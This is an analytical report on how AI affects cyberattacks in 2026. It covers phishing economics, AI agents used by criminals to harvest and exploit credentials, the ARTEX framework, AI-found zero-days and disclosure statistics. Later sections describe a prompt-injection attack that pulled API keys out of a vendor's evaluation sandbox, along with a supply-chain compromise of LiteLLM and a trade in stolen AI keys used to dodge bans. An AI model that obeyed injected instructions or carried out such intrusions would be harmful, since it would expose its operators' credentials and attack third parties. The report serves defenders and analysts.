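The trials are the best evidence for the point about time. In Herley's example, a spammer with $2,800 could reach only 386 people by spending an hour on each. At three cents an email, the same budget now pays for personalised messages to about 93,000 people. Those people might not have been worth an hour of a criminal's time, which made them fairly safe from personalised phishing, but they no longer are. A spammer can still reach far more people with generic messages, and the 93,000 emails have to get past filters.

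The point about language is plausible, but none of these trials tested it. All the human writers were competent in the language they used, so the results don't show how much AI helps criminals who aren't, who probably gain the most. The dating apps show that AI can keep thousands of conversations going at once. But Anthropic gives no figure for users' losses, so the case doesn't show whether an AI earns as much from each victim as a practised scammer does.

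Security companies often say that AI mainly amplifies social engineering. This fairly describes the cases, but the gains vary widely in size. AI saves a great deal of labour on research, writing and chat. It increases clicks much less, and a skilled human can still do better. Criminals with many possible victims and too few staff should gain the most, especially in frauds that need long conversations. A ransomware gang that already phones help desks in good English has less to gain.

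### Defences that work against a convincing lure

AI weakens defences that rely on people or software noticing that a message looks wrong. Jia points out that spelling mistakes and clumsy layouts are already less useful as warnings. AI can also help defenders detect phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to measure the false alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in 20 would have about a 40% chance of raising no false alarms on 18 emails, and at a company that receives 100,000 legitimate emails a day it would block 5,000 of them. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can try their messages on the same models until one gets through.

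Other defences work however convincing the message is. A passkey is a cryptographic key, stored on the user's phone or computer, that works only with the real website's address. If a convincing email leads the user to an exact copy of the login page, the browser will not use the passkey there, and the user has no password to give away. Microsoft says that requiring a second proof of identity in addition to a password blocks over 99% of unauthorised access attempts, and it recommends methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys. The type of second proof matters because services like Tycoon2FA could capture logins protected by ordinary one-time codes.

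Passkeys don't stop device-code phishing, which the domains in one of Jia's cases supported. The victim signs in on the genuine website but unknowingly approves the attacker's device. Companies can switch off device-code sign-in for staff who don't need it. They can also restrict which programs, commands and browser extensions employees may run, which limits the damage from ClickFix and fake AI tools. Approving useful AI tools quickly would help too, because staff who can get the real tool from their employer have less reason to search for it.

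For payments, the best protection is a check through a channel the attacker doesn't control. If Arup's employee had rung the finance chief on a number already on file, the fraud would probably have failed, no matter how good the video was. Requiring a second person to approve large transfers to new accounts also helps, as long as that person checks independently rather than joining the same call.

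Some personalised emails will succeed anyway. Czybik's team advises organisations to assume that attackers will take over some accounts and to limit what they can do next, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work. For example, a clerk's account is less useful to an attacker if it can't open the engineering files or change a supplier's bank details.

Individuals have fewer of these protections. A passkey doesn't protect someone who willingly sends money to a person they believe they love, and nobody else has to approve the transfer. Banks can still intervene. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial had fallen for a real scam shortly before, but his bank declined the transaction.

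## Stolen credentials and unpatched software

Stolen credentials and unpatched software both let attackers in without deceiving anyone. Attackers have to move quickly with either method, because owners can replace stolen keys and patch known flaws. Criminals made money from both methods before AI agents existed, and cases from 2026 give some idea of what the agents add.

### Searching for keys and trying them

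Programs need credentials to use each other's services. A shop's phone app, for example, may hold a key that lets it fetch product photos from the shop's cloud storage. Anyone who downloads the app can take it apart and read the key. If a careless developer used a key that also opens the customer database, whoever finds the key can open the database too.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters who collected such keys on a large scale. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search them for keys. The system tested the keys and sent the working ones to a chat group, sorted into more than 100 types. A similar search gathered access tokens for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. These two searches gave the operator access to most of the victims that Anthropic linked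 to this person.

The operator didn't need a language model to search for keys in code, since free programs that do this are older than today's models, and the operator used one. Using the keys is harder, because a hundred types of key may open a hundred kinds of system, and a thief has to learn how each one works before finding anything worth stealing. Anthropic found that the affiliates often gave Claude a general goal, such as using a particular credential to extract data. Claude then explored the system, wrote scripts and tried again when something failed. The operators often may not have understood the systems themselves.

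Suppose a thief has 500 working keys to unfamiliar services, each worth $100 on average. If each service takes four hours to learn, the thief earns $25 an hour, hardly better than an ordinary job. If an AI agent cuts the thief's own work to 15 minutes per key, the thief earns $400 an hour. Florêncio and Herley argued that criminals ignore weaknesses that few people share because exploiting them doesn't pay. By that reasoning, being unusual protects a system less once an AI can learn it quickly.

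One working credential often leads to others. The affiliates used each one to look for more inside the victim's systems, and created new credentials of their own so they could return after the victim replaced the first. They stored what they stole and sold some of it. They also found keys for AI services, and used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name.

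Another affiliate broke into an online software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A login token lets its holder continue someone else's session without a password. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work.

Victim counts are weak evidence of how much AI helped. A provider that keeps 200 customers' data in one place exposes all 200 when someone breaks in, with or without AI, and suppliers already played a part in 30% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report. The labour saved is better evidence, because without AI the attacker would have had to study the provider's systems and write the programs that copied each customer's data. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so they don't show what a typical thief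 achieves.

The affiliates did all this without Anthropic's strongest models. Its cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The operators weren't especially careful, and one, who searched the Android apps, left a server address and several chat credentials exposed.

### Six hours, and 600 firewalls

The six-hour credential theft that Google disclosed in September 2026 gives a clearer idea of speed, because the six hours included planning and building the tool (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*). According to CyberInsider, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. If the attacker wrote those instructions beforehand, the six hours leave out some of the preparation.

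A competent programmer could write a simple credential harvester in an afternoon. Running it against thousands of different systems is more tedious, because something breaks every few minutes and someone has to find out why. In Google's case, the agents did the repairs. A person working alone might have abandoned the difficult targets or spent all night fixing scripts, so the agents' repairs probably helped more than having them write the first version.

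Such attacks can take little skill. In February 2026, Amazon's threat-intelligence staff reported that a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. Many companies put these devices between their own network and the internet. The attacker got in through administrators' login pages that the victims had left open to the internet with a weak password and no second proof of identity, not through a flaw in the devices. The attacker used commercial AI services to help write tools and plan the work.

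Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skills, and that attempts on well-patched or well-configured systems mostly failed. The attacker then moved on to easier targets. This is close to what one would expect from the economics of mass attacks. AI let someone of modest ability try the same low-effort method on far more victims, but it didn't get them past decent defences. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would probably have protected most of the 600.

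### How a patch gives away the flaw

A software maker fixes a flaw by changing the faulty part of the program. Even if the maker's announcement leaves out the details, anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them and find the change. If the new version checks that a visitor has logged in before it shows a file, the old version presumably didn't, and an attacker knows what to try on machines that still run it.

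Turning the change into an exploit takes more work. An update may contain hundreds of changes unrelated to security. The attacker has to find the one that fixes the flaw, work out how an outsider can reach that part of the program, and test an attack on a copy. Open-source programs are easier to study because their makers publish the code in readable form. Other programs come only as machine instructions, which take more skill to interpret.

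Language models are good at reading code, and a patch is a short piece of code. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Google suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patched flaws than to hunt for zero-days, because the material is finite. A patch shows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, while someone looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program without knowing whether it contains a usable flaw.

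A year earlier, AI agents were not obviously ready for this. In October 2025, *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* described a large gap between the tests agents had taken, often on short pieces of code, and reproducing a flaw in a real web application. To reproduce one, an agent has to install the right version of the program and everything it depends on, and deal with whatever goes wrong.

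By late August 2026, researchers could close that gap in a day. Attackers had been exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print servers before the flaws were public. Within a day of the announcement, security researchers, including some at the company Huntress, had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after the announcement, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and Riley reports that the attackers probably used language models to build their exploits. In Verizon's data, the median time to fix a flaw that attackers were already using was 43 days. Even a company that took half that time would have fixed the PaperCut flaws more than two weeks after GreyNoise tracked the campaign.

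The PaperCut case is better evidence of what AI can do than of what it changed. The researchers used AI, but the evidence that the attackers did is less direct. Attackers also had working exploits before anyone announced these flaws, so the people behind this campaign might have obtained one without AI.

### What time-to-exploit measures

Mandiant's time-to-exploit figure is the average number of days between the patch for a flaw and the first known attack on it, counting only flaws that attackers have used. The average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for flaws disclosed in 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimated it at about minus seven days, meaning the first attack came, on average, about a week before the patch.

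The average in this series falls below zero only because it includes zero-days, so it does not measure how long attackers take to turn a patch into an exploit. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 10, 20 and 30 days after their patches, for an average of 20 days. If they also exploit a fourth flaw 100 days before its patch, the average drops to minus ten, although they have become no faster at turning patches into exploits.

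A few unusual flaws can change the average a lot. Mandiant excluded 15 statistical outliers from its five-day average for 2023, and including them would have raised it to 47 days. The data cover only exploited flaws and detected attacks, so better detection of early attacks would also shorten the average.

Most of the fall can't be due to AI, because the average had already halved before ChatGPT came out. To find out whether AI speeds up attacks on patched software, analysts would need the median delay for known flaws alone, and ideally the delay until mass exploitation. Mass exploitation is the greater threat to most victims, since first attacks usually have few targets.

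### A server that turned patches into attacks

In April 2026, Google's vice-president for threat intelligence, Sandra Joyce, said there was "a very big sense of urgency to patch very quickly". But Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* that Google had not yet seen fully agentic mass attacks in wide use. In September it still hadn't seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but by November it had.

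The evidence came from an attacker's server that was open to the internet by mistake. It held an agentic framework called exploit_agent, connected to several frontier models and some locally run models. The framework monitored popular web programs for security updates and compared the code before and after each one. When it found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and launched it. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The notes in the framework's settings file were in Russian.

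Google's analysts say this was the first time they had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop", according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). The phrase covers only the steps from patch to attack. A person still set up the framework, connected the models and presumably decided what to do with the stolen data. A framework like this could greatly increase what that person can do, since it can respond to a patch at any hour.

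Stolen data on the server shows that the operator had real victims, but not that exploit_agent compromised them. The server also held password-guessing programs, which might account for some of the data. A note in the settings file described the keys for the AI models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so this may have been an early trial. Another note was an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a chatbot's advice, so an AI may well have written part of the framework too.

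AI-written exploits also often fail. Google says defenders now face a flood of exploits that don't work, despite claims that they do. A criminal who downloads ten of them and tests each by hand may waste a week. Failures slow an automated system much less, because it can try every draft on real targets and keep whatever works. If only one draft in 20 worked, the operator might hardly notice the other 19, though the failed attempts would give defenders more chances to detect the system. Defenders also lose time checking whether each new exploit is a real threat.

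### ARTEX and similar tools

Few criminals need to build an agentic framework, because they can download one. Several groups of programmers have published frameworks that automate penetration testing, in which companies hire specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Attackers use these frameworks on systems without the owners' permission.

The most widely used of these tools is ARTEX. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, describes how it works. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands and run them, with little further help. Since at least August, attackers have used it against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others around the world. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.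 They used it to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also broke into ConnectWise, a cloud backup supplier, and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers.

(The FBI and CISA now write "super intelligence" where most people write "artificial intelligence". The alerts are about ordinary language models.)

ARTEX spread quickly. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026), published it in the summer of 2026 for authorised testing. The developer removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version also exists. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Some of these probably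 belong to legitimate testers, and the count leaves out panels behind a firewall, so it doesn't show how many attackers use ARTEX.

Attackers also use other frameworks. One used Cairn against the US aerospace sector, and another used an adapted version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan organisations across Asia for flaws, as Riley reports. Google has also found a Chinese state-linked group building its own framework, probably for spying. In a notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the FBI calls ARTEX one example of a broader move to largely automated attacks.

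ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one, which can be Claude, GPT or a cheaper alternative. On the attackers' installations that investigators examined, ARTEX mostly used models from the DeepSeek Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' reasonable ability, low price and lack of visible restrictions when the user describes the task as penetration testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise points to cheap open models and to people who illegally resell access to other models. Attackers looking for weak targets therefore don't seem to need the best model available.

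### Flaws that exist in only one place

In *FBI ARTEX Alert*, Todd interprets the FBI's findings as a sign that AI attacks are "logging in, not breaking in". The FBI's alert only partly supports this. It lists about 15 ways ARTEX users entered victims' systems. Roughly a third involve credentials or trusted connections between companies, such as weak administrator passwords, leaked logins and passwords left in the code of a web page. Most of the others involve faults in web applications, such as pages that fail to check who is requesting data. The alert doesn't count how often attackers used each method, so it doesn't show which kind was more common.

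Many of these faults don't fit the usual division into known flaws and zero-days. The FBI says that ARTEX is especially good at finding weaknesses in minor systems that get less attention, such as supplier portals, staff applications and old services. Companies often write these systems themselves, so if a supplier portal has a fault, no vendor will announce a patch and nobody else runs the same program. The fault is of a familiar type that any good tester would recognise, but it will be found only if someone checks the portal.

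Human attackers had little reason to look for flaws in one-off software, because an exploit for a program that only one company uses works on only one target. Suppose a specialist's time costs $2,000 per portal, and there is a 5% chance of finding a flaw worth $20,000 to a criminal. The average attempt brings in $1,000, for a net loss of $1,000. If an AI agent does the same search for $20, the average attempt makes a profit of $980. Faster exploits for known flaws give the same victims less time to patch, whereas cheap searches of one-off software expose companies that attackers used to leave alone. Keeping commercial software up to date won't protect those companies from flaws in their own software.

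### Whether speed and scale change much

Google's November report says that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", giving compromised credentials and unpatched systems as examples, but that the speed and scale are new. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) likewise says that agentic offensive frameworks don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) makes the same point in its title. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to".

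This evidence carries weight because CISA had responded to numerous incidents by November, at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure operators. The entry methods the FBI lists were already familiar ten years ago. In this report's terms, AI has made existing methods easier and has let some attackers use methods they couldn't manage before. None of these cases involves a kind of attack that was impossible without AI.

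But CISA itself says that with these frameworks attackers target more organisations and try a wider variety of paths, and it may no longer be safe to leave a server unpatched for a fortnight. The claim that the tools add no new capability also depends on who the "typical" attacker is. ARTEX mostly saves time for a skilled penetration tester, but the FBI says people with minimal expertise can use it for complex attacks on several victims at once.

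The main argument for less alarm is that these tools are noisy. They send many requests in quick succession, try variations whenever something fails, and leave traces in victims' records. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity". Some users of ARTEX haven't removed its name from their traffic. A company that watches its network should notice such an attack more easily than one by a patient human intruder.

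Noticing the attack only helps if someone responds in time. If an intrusion starts at seven in the evening and takes three hours, but the security staff don't read the alerts until nine the next morning, the attack succeeds even though it was easy to see. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who may isolate a system during an incident and to rehearse doing it. Smaller companies that can't staff a night shift would have to let software disconnect machines automatically and accept that it will sometimes do so unnecessarily.

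The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which fits the spread of ARTEX. But ARTEX is easy to recognise, so some of the rise may come from investigators learning what to look for. *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns* (Geller, 2026) reports that Google considers the change critical and expects the agentic frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve. That would remove the defenders' main advantage and make the attacks harder to count.

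## Newly found flaws and attacks on AI systems

Most of the attackers described so far used weaknesses that were already public or that any good tester would have recognised. AI might also help attackers find flaws that nobody else knows about, and companies' own AI systems give them new targets. Both happened in 2026, though neither necessarily means a new kind of attack. A newly found flaw can resemble others that attackers have exploited for years. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described two operations that involved previously unknown flaws, but concluded that none of its cases depended on a technique defenders had never seen.

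### A zero-day that needed a password

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Well-known cybercriminals were planning together to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let them bypass two-factor authentication on a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing servers. Google told the tool's maker, which has since released a patch.

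The attackers still needed a valid username and password, so the exploit mainly made stolen passwords more useful. Suppose that 50,000 servers run the tool, half of them require a second proof of identity, and the attackers have working passwords for 1% of them. Without the exploit they can get into 250 servers, and with it 500. An exploit that needed no password would open all 50,000. The flaw was still serious for administrators who relied on the second proof.

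Older testing tools would probably have missed this flaw. Many of them feed a program strange input until it crashes, or scan its code for known dangerous patterns. This flaw didn't cause a crash. The developer had written the program to assume that certain requests could be trusted, which contradicted the rule that everyone needs a second proof. A language model can infer from the code what the developer wanted the rule to do and find the exception. Google thinks frontier models are increasingly good at this, although they still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

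Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think they used its own Gemini. The script had teaching-style comments, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and a made-up but official-looking severity score. These are good signs that AI wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it by reading the code and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit. The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which points slightly towards AI, but human testers find such mistakes too.

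Google says its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with it, so the attack might have failed without Google's intervention. The case is good evidence that criminals can now develop a zero-day exploit with AI's help, but it has no known victims.

### From a suspected flaw to a victim

An AI model may report a flaw that doesn't exist or is no use to an attacker. Someone has to validate the flaw by showing that an exploit works on a test copy of the program before it is worth trying on a victim. Many supposed exploits fail this test. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of the 21 October release of patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind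 many websites. Most of them didn't work and were probably AI-written.

Anthropic's September report describes a group that automated both finding and validating flaws. The members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province, and Anthropic considers their work espionage. Two were computing undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a Chinese security company. Their Claude agents studied the software inside network appliances, such as firewalls. The agents suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits for them, tested these on copies in the group's lab and revised them until they worked. The members set up this process and used the results, and parts of it kept running while they were away.

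One of these workflows produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings" in a month, though Anthropic doesn't say how many were real. If it produced a dozen every month and a quarter were real, the group would collect 36 zero-days a year. By comparison, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 that attackers used worldwide in 2025. In a related effort, the group studied a major security product that companies use to detect intruders, found several unknown flaws and confirmed them in its lab. It also had working exploits for several families of appliances.

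The group targeted about 50 organisations and tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government bodies in several countries. Anthropic doesn't report that these attempts succeeded or that they relied on the new flaws. When members worked inside networks themselves, they had got in through their automated exploits, weak or stolen passwords, or control panels left open to the internet. All the victims of this hands-on work were in China. The group also took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, presumably through one of its automated workflows.

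Each use of a zero-day risks alerting the software's maker, who may release a patch, so an attacker with a working password has little to gain from using the flaw instead. The group may have been saving its zero-days for targets with no easier way in, or planning to sell them. Anthropic may also have missed some uses of them, since it sees only what the group did with Claude.

A lone French-speaking activist used a new flaw much sooner. In the spring of 2026, the activist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that provide their software. The flaw was in how WordPress, a program for running websites, handles reinstallation, and it gave the attacker an administrator account without a password. In one session, Claude helped the attacker write and debug the exploit and build a test setup for it. The exploit then worked on at least four websites. Anthropic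 calls the flaw "previously undocumented" but doesn't say whether Claude or the attacker noticed it first.

The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, and the WordPress flaw probably accounts for only some of these successes. On a platform that political campaigns use, for example, the activist's agents took about 140,000 records through a search function that the company had left exposed. Some of the records included people's political opinions. The activist combined the stolen material with data from earlier leaks and published a service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

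| Case | Found | Validated | Used on victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' two-factor bypass | One flaw, probably with AI's help | Unclear | No known victims |
| Hunan group, network appliances | More than a dozen possible flaws in a month | Working exploits for several product families | Attempts on governments, no reported success |
| Hunan group, security product | Several flaws | Yes, in its own lab | None reported |
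| Activist, WordPress | One flaw, finder unknown | Yes, in a test setup | At least four websites |

The number of flaws that attackers find with AI is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they do with those flaws. The group that found the most is not confirmed to have used a new flaw against any victim, while an activist broke into several sites with a single flaw.

Some state-linked groups use AI mainly to validate exploits. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws one after another and check exploits for them. Google thinks this would be impractical without AI. Another state-linked group told Gemini to act as a security expert and look for flaws in router software, but Google doesn't report that the group found any.

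### Twice as many disclosures

Individual cases can't show whether attackers as a whole are using more new flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers January 2025 to August 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that the number of publicly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

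Software makers and other defenders found many of these flaws. Google itself reported 401 of the 433 flaws in its Chrome browser in July, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, and by The Star as *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). In the story, Chrome's director of engineering, Doug Turner, credits better AI models and Google's investment in using them.

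AI probably does not explain all of the doubling. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks public data on flaws, notes that more organisations can now issue the official identifiers, so people report some flaws that would once have gone unrecorded. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database also rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, mostly before AI agents could do much of this work. But that rise averaged about 29% a year, whereas disclosures doubled in seven months in 2026. This acceleration is easier to explain if AI contributed to it.

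Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. A company that treated all 10,740 of August's flaws as equally urgent would waste nearly all its effort.

The flaws that AI finds are more serious on average. Of those that Google identified as probably AI-discovered, half let an attacker run commands remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at important software, so it doesn't mean that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws. The sample is also incomplete, because official records have no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without registering them.

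Attackers can exploit flaws that defenders' AI has found, so they don't always need AI to find flaws themselves. Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and US authorities warned about it in February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days. Some stole data, and others installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

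### Whether zero-days surged

Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig quotes the September report as saying that the rise comes from the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". That seems hard to reconcile with August, when Google counted 22 exploited zero-days, compared with an average of about eight a month in 2025.

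The monthly averages resolve most of the conflict. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives the average for January to August 2026 as 11 zero-days a month. That makes about 88 in total. If 22 of them came in August, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly more than in 2025. (Otto gives 11 as the average for the months before August, which would put the total closer to 99. Either way, August stands out.)

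| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | about 8 | about 11 |
| Known flaws (the remainder) | about 3 | about 7 |
| Rated high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Rated lower | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The table shows Google's totals as monthly averages, on the assumption that every zero-day is among the exploited flaws. Zero-days still make up most of the exploited flaws Google saw, but exploitation of known flaws more than doubled, while exploitation of zero-days rose by a little over a third. Known flaws account for about four of the seven extra flaws a month. The whole increase came from flaws that Google rates high risk. Google's statement is therefore fair if it means that attackers are using more of the most dangerous flaws and using them soon after disclosure, but it would be misleading if readers took it to mean that zero-days hadn't increased.

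August could be the start of a surge or just an unusual month. A month with 22 zero-days would occur only about once in 3,000 months if they arrived independently at the earlier rate, but they don't, since one attack may use several together and one investigation may uncover a batch. Google repeated the figure in November, as Markovic reports, and again compared a single month with a yearly average. Comparing it with the highest month of 2025 would be fairer.

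Google's yearly counts of exploited zero-days also vary, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At its average rate so far, 2026 would end with about 130, well above any of those years, though August accounts for much of the difference. If the rest of the year matched August, the total would be about 175. Google revises these counts as investigators discover past incidents, so the recent figures may still rise.

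AI's share of the increase is unknown because the public records don't show how attackers found a flaw. Google counts a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available. That excludes everything the Hunan group tested only in its lab, as well as the criminals' two-factor bypass if they never used it. AI could therefore give attackers many new flaws before the count of exploited zero-days changed.

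Other counts don't all show the same trend. The Bloomberg story found no rise in CISA's list of exploited flaws by late July. Cyber Daily's *AI-driven disclosures are collapsing the window for defenders to patch vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 saw newly exploited flaws increase by up to 40%. Zero Day Clock, which combines several public lists, counts 674 additions in the first eight months of 2026, nearly five times Google's 141. CISA lists both old and new flaws, while Google's 141 seem to include only flaws disclosed this year. If attackers had switched from old flaws to new ones without attacking more flaws overall, Google's figure would rise but CISA's would not.

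Such a switch would make sense because when defenders find and patch flaws faster, fewer are left for attackers to discover as zero-days. Each patch also adds to the known flaws that companies have to fix, and Verizon's data show that companies were already falling behind in 2025. Attackers who can quickly turn patches into exploits would then have more flaws to choose from each month.

### Making an AI hand over its keys

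AI systems are themselves new targets for attackers. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't always distinguish them. For example, if someone hides a line on a web page telling an AI assistant to send its user's files to a stranger, an assistant summarising that page may do it. Security workers call this prompt injection.

In one case in Anthropic's report, a Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection against an AI vendor. The criminal had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. The vendor ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from its other systems. The attacker planted malicious instructions there and obtained the credentials stored in it, including the vendor's keys to several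 AI companies' models. The attacker then used those keys in further attacks on the vendor and others.

The same person, or people using the same servers, then attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days. They had found one route that worked and tried it on every company with small changes. AI agents searched for ways in and tested them in parallel, while a person chose the targets. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these companies lost anything. The attacker said they wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed, and Anthropic says the attacker never broke into its own systems.

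Google also reported in May that attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of frontier models. They instead attacked the software that connects programs to the models, such as LiteLLM, which lets a company use models from many AI companies and so may store keys for all of them. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have planted malicious code in LiteLLM and several other products. The code stole credentials from the organisations that installed it, and the group passed these on to ransomware and extortion gangs. The other products included Trivy, an ordinary security scanner, so the method didn't depend on LiteLLM's connection with AI.

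New AI software also has many ordinary flaws. Markovic reports that Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. More than 1,500 of them were disclosed in 2026, roughly 2.5% of all the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026. Half of the 2026 flaws were in tools for building and coordinating AI agents, which attackers sometimes reach through prompt injection. Another 212 were in programs that run models. Nearly a quarter of those arose because the program didn't ask for a login or because an outsider could make it send requests on their behalf, mistakes programmers have been making since long before language models.

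### The trade in stolen AI access

A stolen AI key lets someone else run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, so other criminals will pay for one. Brokers buy stolen keys and supply resellers, who offer cheap access to AI models and replace each key when it stops working. Some resellers also steal from their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group claimed to sell discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, the malicious program stayed on the victim's computer and collected new logins after the victim had reset the old ones.

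Attackers can also get cheap, anonymous access without stealing anything. Google found Chinese-linked groups using software that pools many accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. One group tried a program that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them, apparently to exploit free trials. Google says these setups help attackers avoid usage limits and keep working when a company bans one of their accounts.

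Stolen keys make misuse harder to count and to stop. The activist who attacked political parties used only stolen keys for a month and switched between them, so the malicious requests mixed with the owners' normal ones. If someone spreads 1,000 requests evenly over 20 stolen keys, each owner's account gains only 50, which may be a tiny fraction of its usual traffic. Studies of banned accounts, such as the one by Guru and colleagues, probably miss many people who use stolen keys, and a ban would fall on the victim of the theft.

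### New methods and old thefts

Most of these attacks on AI systems are old, if a method counts as new only when no attacker could have used it before. Criminals have long collected leaked keys, tampered with popular software and sold bargains that turn out to be traps. They now use these methods against AI companies and their customers because the stolen keys are easy to resell. The companies can take the usual precautions, such as keeping keys out of public code, replacing them often and limiting the spending on each key.

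Prompt injection is more plausibly new, because attackers couldn't mislead programs with ordinary sentences until programs began to follow them. It resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a website's form and the database carries it out. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. Language models have no equally reliable separation, so a company can't fix the problem with a single patch and has to limit what the model can access. In the sandbox case, the attacker used a new method to get a set of keys, which is a familiar target. If the vendor had given its test environment only keys that had low spending limits and didn't work outside the tests, the same trick would have gained the attacker very little.

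Access to a restricted model is a more unusual target. Anthropic says some groups try to reach such models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and programmes that give trusted customers early access. A developer that shares a powerful model with a few dozen organisations depends on all of them to protect it, because an attacker can get in through the most careless one. If 50 organisations had access and each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of it in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 64%.

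## What AI does after the break-in

Most of an attacker's work comes after getting into a network. Criminals can buy access from a broker, as Medusa does, but skilled people have usually done the rest by hand, one victim at a time. AI's largest effect may therefore be to let a group run more intrusions with the same staff, however it gets in.

Suppose four people in a gang each work 160 hours a month, and each intrusion takes 40 hours of work after entry. They can handle 16 victims a month. If brokers offer them 100 stolen logins a month, most go unused, and an AI that stole another 100 would only give them a better choice of victims. An AI that cut the work after entry to eight hours would let them handle 80 victims a month.

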